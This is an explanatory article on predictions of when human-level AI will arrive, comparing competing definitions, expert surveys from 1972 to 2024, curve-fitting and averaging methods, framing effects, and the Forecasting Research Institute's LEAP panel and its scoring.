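# Predictions of Human-Level AI and of Its Economic and Existential Consequences

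## What counts as human-level AI, and how to read a predicted date

Human-level AI is a general term for artificial intelligence that can do what people can do. Researchers, philosophers, economists and professional forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive, and many have also predicted its consequences, including very fast economic growth, falling wages and, in the most pessimistic forecasts, human extinction. Until a few years ago, most predicted dates ranged from about 20 years away to 200 or more. Some forecasters now expect human-level AI within a year or two.

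For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five refused to guess, and all but two of the other 18 chose to stay anonymous. The two who went on record gave the earliest and latest dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. The average was 2099. Four people named 2040 or earlier, nobody named a year from 2041 to 2067, and seven named 2118 or later. Brooks thought Kurzweil's date was nonsense and, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), expected machines about as smart as a mouse by 2029. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks called himself an outlier and wished he had said 2300.

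In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, and the answers varied just as widely. Kurzweil again said 2029. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found "a small number of decades" credible. The economist Robin Hanson expected it to take a century or so if engineers learn to copy human brains into software, and two to four centuries if they don't.

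But these people were not all predicting the same thing. Brooks said well over 100 years, after rewriting the question to ask about machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs a Swiss AI laboratory, answered "soon" and then talked about the price of computing power.

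These guesses are all old. The range "20 to 200 years" describes forecasts up to the early 2020s, and several current forecasts are well under 20 years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted that some leaders of top AI laboratories expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual term for human-level AI in recent forecasts) within one to four years. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the middle forecast had moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in roughly six years, though for a lower bar than many definitions set. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive as soon as 2027. Kurzweil's guess of 2029, the earliest in Ford's book, no longer looks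 unusual beside these forecasts.

### The competing definitions

Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Vincent Müller set a fairly low bar in their 2012 and 2013 survey of AI experts. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the same term for a much higher bar, which is met when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People mix the two up. For example, Sarma and colleagues, in their passage on surveys, quote Müller and Bostrom's wording as if AI Impacts had used it.

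AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In its 2023 survey, the median answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, so the choice of target can shift a forecast by nearly seven decades.

Other forecasters leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines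 Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, requires more skill, defining AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, which the evaluation organisation METR cites among other definitions, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

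Suppose any firm could rent a system that did practically all the tasks in every desk job better than nine in ten professionals, for half the wage. It has no body and can't fix a leaking pipe. Whether it counts as human-level AI depends on whose definition applies.

| Definition | Does the office system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Most professions, at a typical human's level (Müller and Bostrom) | Perhaps. It depends on whether desk jobs make up most professions |
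| Every task, better and more cheaply (AI Impacts, HLMI) | No. One leaking pipe rules it out |
| Every occupation automatable (AI Impacts, full automation of labor) | No, unless someone could also build a machine that does plumbing |
| 90% of non-physical tasks, at the level of a very good professional (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks, at the level of top experts (AI Futures Project) | No. The best people in each field still beat it |
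| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Perhaps. It depends on how much of the economy's value comes from physical work |

Two forecasters who had predicted human-level AI for the same year could disagree about whether it had arrived when this system went on sale, if one of them also required a robot that could do plumbing.

A predicted date also depends on whether the AI only has to exist or people have to be using it. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capable system exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it; when products and workplaces adopt it; and when the economy or the balance of power between countries measurably changes. The gaps between these moments can be long. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100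 million users within two months), so the gaps may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Brooks's case for a late date depends on this distinction. He argued in 2019 that a human-level AI must at least be able to drive a car. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, had said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that human-level AI was at least that far off, and probably much further. A reader commented that Urmson was talking about the spread of the cars, and that Urmson expected the first small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that those early cars would work only in limited areas and would not match a human driver. The reader still had a point, because the time a technology takes to spread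 is poor evidence of when it first works.

Clearer definitions would narrow the spread of predicted dates but not eliminate it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to beliefs that technical knowledge cannot settle, such as whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating. Kurzweil treats that acceleration as a law, and people who don't will draw different conclusions from the same computer chips.

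### What a predicted date stands for

A single predicted date summarizes a full forecast, which gives the probability that human-level AI will exist by the end of 2030, by the end of 2031, and so on. This probability can only stay level or rise from year to year. The year it reaches 50% is the median date, the date usually given in headlines. Many forecasters also give a 10% date, to show how early they think human-level AI could plausibly arrive, and a 90% date, to show how late.

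AI Impacts asks each survey respondent for only three points, either by fixing the probabilities and asking for years or by fixing the years and asking for probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and combines the curves into one. Both steps take judgement, so the published median depends partly on the analyst's choices.

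It also matters how one averages people. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, singled out the part of Müller and Bostrom's survey that went to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The mean answers were 2034, 2072 and 2168. A handful of people who name very remote years can drag a mean out by a century and barely move a median. (Ford's 2099 was a mean. Had Brooks said 2300 at the time, it would have been about 2105.)

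Two forecasters can give the same median date for human-level AI and still disagree about nearly everything that matters for planning. Vera and Tom are two invented forecasters making predictions at the end of 2026.

| | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2029 | 2039 |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 35% | 5% |
| Median date | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% date | None | 2065 |

Two forecasters can give the same date for human-level AI and still disagree about how likely it is in the next ten years. Suppose Vera and Tom both say 2050. Vera thinks present methods will either get there soon or stall for generations, perhaps forever. Tom expects steady progress over a distance he believes he can judge. For a government deciding whether to prepare in the next ten years, the chance of human-level AI in that time is about one in three if Vera is right and one in twenty if Tom is. Real forecasts resemble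 Vera's in giving early dates a significant chance. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

Vera's most likely single year might be 2031, long before her median. That year is called the mode, and readers often mistake it for a median. The timeline in *AI 2027*, for example, was a modal forecast, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, already had a median of 2028 when it came out, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

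### Forecasts with an "if"

Many forecasts are conditional. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes a world war or economic collapse. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group admits that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary material had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

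A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development can differ greatly from an overall forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2032 if nobody slows it down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown. Her overall forecast is the average of the two, 40%. Quoting her 60% without the condition overstates that forecast by 20 percentage points.

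Sometimes the condition is that the event happens at all. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Only then came the question of when, supposing that it does happen, and there the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's own heading gives 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between those years. (This is only approximate, since medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly.)

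### The two kinds of harm

Forecasters who predict consequences as well as a date worry about two kinds of harm: economic disruption, and a threat to humanity's existence if people lose control of a superintelligent system. Ford named both in *When Will Science Achieve AI*.

Economic hardship here means that people lose their jobs or much of their pay because machines do the work more cheaply. It can happen while the economy booms. Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that machines as capable as brains would displace people from almost all jobs while the economy perhaps doubled every month. He added that humans would get rich "collectively" because they would own most of the capital. But people who own no capital get no share of that wealth unless someone gives them one.

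An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The definition includes a world where people live on, perhaps in comfort, under AI systems they can never again overrule. It excludes a depression, or even a terrible war, from which the survivors recover. Because an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible, the term also excludes badly handled automation, after which a society can still change its taxes and laws.

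Both kinds of harm could occur before any machine meets every definition in the table. The office system could put accountants out of work even if it couldn't do plumbing, and Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may become dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research before it meets anyone's definition of AGI.

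## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know the technology better than anyone else, so an obvious way to predict when human-level AI will arrive is to survey many of them and combine their answers. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The median dates, calculated from hundreds of separate guesses, were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor.

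### How a survey produces a year

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, all the authors it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, including the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid for their time. In total, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts asked most questions of only a random subset of respondents, so 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation.

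Half the respondents got probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the year by which each would be reached, while the rest got dates (for HLMI, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and estimated the probability by each date. Each person got the same type of question throughout.

To turn each person's three answers into a curve, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and climb towards 100%. Two numbers control the curve. The shape, k, sets how slowly the probability builds up at the start, and the scale, θ, stretches the whole curve over a shorter or longer time. For each respondent, software picks the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers. When k is 2, the probability that the event has happened within t years is

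F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

As an example, two invented respondents, Ines and Jonas, answer at the end of 2023. Ines is given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and she answers 3 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 10 years for 50% and 23 years for 90%. Jonas is given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and he answers 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40. A curve with k = 2 and θ = 6 comes within about a percentage point of all of Ines's answers. At 10 years, t/θ is 1.67, and the formula gives 1 − 2.67 × 0.189, or 50%. Jonas's answers fit a curve with k = 2 and θ = 29. The last step is to average the two curves' probabilities for each year.

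| Years after the survey | Ines's curve | Jonas's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 40 | 99% | 40% | 70% |
| 87 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The average reaches 50% after 20 years, so the median date in this survey of two people would be 2043. Ines's median is 2033 and Jonas's is about 2072, which gives a midpoint of about 2052. Averaging probabilities gives an earlier year because Ines is already close to certain by the time Jonas's probability rises much above zero. Her probability then has almost no room to rise, so the 90% date, 2110, depends entirely on Jonas. If he had answered "never", the average would have approached 50% but never passed it.

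In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2288, more than two centuries after the median date, because a minority of respondents thought it was very far off.

A gamma curve can pass through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found cases where the software matched two of a person's answers and the third had almost no effect on the fit. In one, the respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The combined result hardly changed, however, when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

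The choice of average matters much more. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work well, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. Adamczewski instead takes the median of everyone's probabilities in each year. Compared with the mean of those probabilities, this gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the group appear more certain. He chose the median largely for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

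### From 1972 to 2024

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until 2024) lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI. In the earliest, from 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when there would be a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected one within 20 years, almost another third said 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022, a longer wait than most groups in recent surveys expected. AI Impacts points out that the survey conflicts with the common belief that early AI researchers were shockingly optimistic, though some famous ones were.

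Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* to four groups, by invitation only. The groups were small and very different from one another:

- 43 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, with a median date of 2048
- 72 people from conferences on AGI and its impacts, with a median date of 2040
- 26 members of the Greek AI association, with a median date of 2050
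- 29 of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, with a median date of 2050

All 170 together gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. (AI Impacts' list shows these pooled figures in the row for the most-cited scientists, which is a slip.)

One would expect the earliest date to come from the AGI conferences, because people who expect a project to succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts makes both points, and adds that these researchers may also know the most about the problem. Their early dates are therefore hard to correct for, since some of the difference is bias and some may be knowledge. Outsiders can give even earlier dates. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median date was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts.

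AI Impacts avoided the problem of polling at enthusiasts' conferences by inviting everyone who had published at chosen venues. Its first survey drew 352 authors from the 2015 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML conferences, 21% of those invited. Their combined median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second survey, which put almost identical questions to recent authors at the same two conferences in the summer of 2022. The median among its 738 participants was 2060, only one year earlier than in the first survey, despite six years of rapid progress.

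In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey, and found that their combined median forecast for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Changed wording may explain some of this shift, since Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of HLMI. But there is no sign that researchers were steadily becoming less doubtful in this period.

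In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median forecast for HLMI fell to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor fell from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts had recruited respondents from six venues instead of the previous two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
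| Michie, 1972 | 67 | | 2022 | |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The rows don't all describe the same event. Müller and Bostrom's survey used a lower bar, which probably explains some of the gap between its date of 2040 and the first AI Impacts survey's date of 2061. Only the three AI Impacts rows are directly comparable.

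Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Both surveys also asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Since HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task, including the hardest, one might have expected the shifts to be more similar. Perhaps researchers have firm views on particular tasks but only a vague sense of when machines will be able to do everything, which a year of striking news can shift more easily.

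Researchers disagree widely, which a single median doesn't show. When Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said not much, and only 10% said a lot.

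AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that researchers' expectations kept moving earlier, though they did not do so on every subject. The median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd, who adds that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The respondents answered before AI's advances in 2025 and 2026, so even this survey, the newest in the series, is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

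### Two ways of asking, two dates

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in roughly 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in roughly 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so the difference came from the wording of the question rather than from systematically different beliefs. It also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In the group asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the typical answer was 20 years. In the group asked for probabilities, the typical answer was 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

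Forecasts of more familiar milestones also depend on how the question is framed. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could take over a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is fair, but it means 2047 is only a midpoint between the two results. If they had asked the same people only about fixed years, they would have reported a date ten years later.

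Changes from one survey to the next are more reliable than the dates themselves. AI Impacts uses both framings every time and leaves the wording almost unchanged, so any bias should be similar each year. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later forecasts expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample, so researchers did change their minds between the two surveys.

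### Why full automation comes 69 years later

The difference between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor is much larger than the difference between framings, and harder to explain. HLMI covers every task, and an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than human workers, it is difficult to see what would stop them from doing the job. Full automation should therefore be possible by the time HLMI exists, if not before, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high as that of HLMI.

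The survey results instead put HLMI well before full automation. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 20% until 2051 or 80% until 2843. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Different people answered the two questions, so no single researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were drawn at random from one population, and their answers can't both be right. The gap between them was more than 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

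The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation also appears in the median answers, so the method of averaging didn't create it. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those who were given fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

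Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects a world war might give a later date for full automation. This can't be the main reason, though. To lower a 50% chance by 2047 to below 20%, respondents would have to think it more than 60% likely that some disaster would derail science in the next 24 years, and few people are that pessimistic.

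Another possible explanation is that people picture robots when they think of occupations and software when they think of tasks. Plumbing and surgery need hands, and robotics has often lagged behind software. The survey itself contains some evidence against this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most popular categories were mostly desk jobs. Computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field, came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, and then management and the arts.

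Those warm-up questions may well partly explain why the date for full automation was later than the date for HLMI. People who got the full automation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and had then tried to think of the job that would be hardest to automate. People who got the HLMI question had not. It is easier to grant that machines could do "every task" in the abstract than to imagine them replacing a particular colleague, with all the odd things she does in a week. If this is right, we can't tell from the survey whether the later date is more considered or is skewed because people had just been thinking about the hardest cases.

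Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider only what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and respondents who had that in mind would have added decades for laws, customs and the slow replacement of equipment. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on their experience testing the questions.

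Adamczewski treats the questions about HLMI and full automation as two attempts to ask the same thing and merges the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He also found that the press and other writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the one for full automation, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date. Merging the answers corrects that imbalance. But if only one of the questions misled people, the date from the other is better than 2073, and nobody yet knows which date that is.

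### The researchers who did not reply

AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the researchers it contacted for its 2023 survey. If the other 85% hold different views, the published dates do not represent the whole group.

AI Impacts has a fairly good defence of its response rate. Large surveys of specialists often get similar rates, and a larger survey of AI researchers with similar recruiting managed only 4%. The invitation was vague, so people could not easily decline because they disliked the topic, and the payments attracted people with no special interest in it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

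AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years sooner than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

Such a check can't detect differences of opinion between people with the same background. For example, some people may delete the email because they think the whole subject is silly. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks this figure is too high.

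If the figure is right, these people make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. Even if all of them would have given HLMI no chance by 2047, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the combined chance of HLMI by 2047 would fall only from 50% to about 46%. Non-response would have to be far more closely tied to opinion than anyone has shown to distort the results as much as the choice between two wordings.

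### Experts who are not forecasters

Knowing how to build AI is a different skill from predicting when it will be built, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They note that experts in other fields have often forecast badly, their own respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and the answers differ so widely that most must be badly wrong.

Their main reply is that the average of many poor guesses can be a good guess. This is true when the errors point in different directions, so that a person who is 20 years too early offsets one who is 20 years too late, but not when everyone errs in the same direction. The framing effects show that AI researchers sometimes do, because a change of wording shifted the whole group's answers, and the forecast about mathematics looks like another shared error. Inviting 40,000 people instead of 20,000 would not have corrected either error.

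AI Impacts also argues that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate AI quickly or wait is relying on some view of how soon AI will matter, and the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are probably a better basis than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but it only weakly supports planning around 2047, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful study.

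Adamczewski would not report a single year. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests saying that researchers think it unlikely (20%) that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and probable (80%) that they will by 2103.

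## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts pays its respondents the same however accurate their forecasts are, and it has questioned most of them only once. Organisers of standing panels try to fix both problems by questioning the same people repeatedly, asking for their reasons, and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. The first continuous panel of AI experts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years.

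Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants get five or six questions about once a month. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters receive $1,000, though the typical superforecaster spends 90 minutes on each survey and the typical expert spends 44 minutes.

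For most questions about a quantity, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, forecasters give three numbers: a middle estimate, a low one with a 25% chance that the true value is lower, and a high one with a 25% chance that it is higher. Murphy and colleagues used these numbers to calculate that about half of the total spread came from forecasters' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. Little of the disagreement was between professions, and economists' forecasts hardly differed from those of people in the AI industry.

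Panel members also explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute turns some of what they write into new questions. In the first survey they listed the main cognitive weaknesses of AI, and in the second they predicted how many of the panel's experts would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030.

LEAP also has a low response rate. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, or 7%, which is less than half of AI Impacts' rate. Others joined by different routes, including recommendations from colleagues. Among those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of those who responded, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had invited, and the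 results barely changed.

### How the scoring works

LEAP awards prizes for accuracy on top of the fixed fee. For events that either happen or don't, the institute uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
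- if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Her expected score worsens to 0.30 if she claims to be certain, and to 0.25 if she reports 50%. The institute scores forecasts of quantities with other rules that have the same property. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes can undermine this incentive. If only the very best scores win anything, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by giving extreme answers.

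Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asks about near dates, to find out who forecasts those best and what those people expect in the long run. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who are good at predicting next year's test results are also good at predicting the 2050s, and there is no evidence on that yet. Even near dates have been difficult to forecast, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted much slower progress than occurred on a test of hard programming problems.

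### The panel's dates for AGI

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a direct question about AGI. For the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI means an affordable system that does desk jobs better than nine in ten professionals. (A footnote in the institute's summary sets a higher bar, better than the top human performance, so it isn't entirely clear which one the panel members had in mind.)

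The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 allows for the possibility that the panel never agrees this century.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
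|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%. This is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median is about 2057. For the superforecasters, the same correction lowers the chance by 2047 from 50% to 40%.

Multiplying group medians gives only an approximate result. Suppose three panel members put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 20% and 60% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 16% and 24%, with a median of 24%. The error disappears if the members who are more confident that AGI will come also expect it sooner. That is probably true of most of the panel, so 2057 should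 be roughly right.

### How opinions moved in nine months

The same survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panel members answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10.

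The experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the experts, the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Because the same people answered the same question both times, the shift can't be due to a change in who replied, as it could be in a series of separate surveys. The shift was fairly small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

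### Letting the panel decide

The institute settles questions with outside data where it can, such as published test results or company reports. Some questions, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid", have no such data. For these, when the date arrives, the institute plans to ask the panel what has happened and score the earlier forecasts against the panel's answer.

In November 2025 one question of this type drew criticism. Panel members had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid version, AI equals or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

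Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, noticed the mistake. The blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose, using percentages from titotal's article, that a panel member thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose it. LEAP scores forecasts like this by their squared error, so 36% is her best answer. Reading it as her probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by 13 percentage points.

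The institute corrected the wording in its paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". But the correction can't show what the experts believed. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% is likely a mix of answers to different questions.

The institute defended its approach by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct question impossible to score. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal agreed. But titotal would still ask people directly how likely they think rapid progress is, and add a separate question about the panel for scoring. This would have taken each person perhaps another minute and produced the number most readers wanted.

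Bouchard also objected to the "slow" description, which already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panel members had no slower option, so those who expected less progress than that had to count it as "slow".

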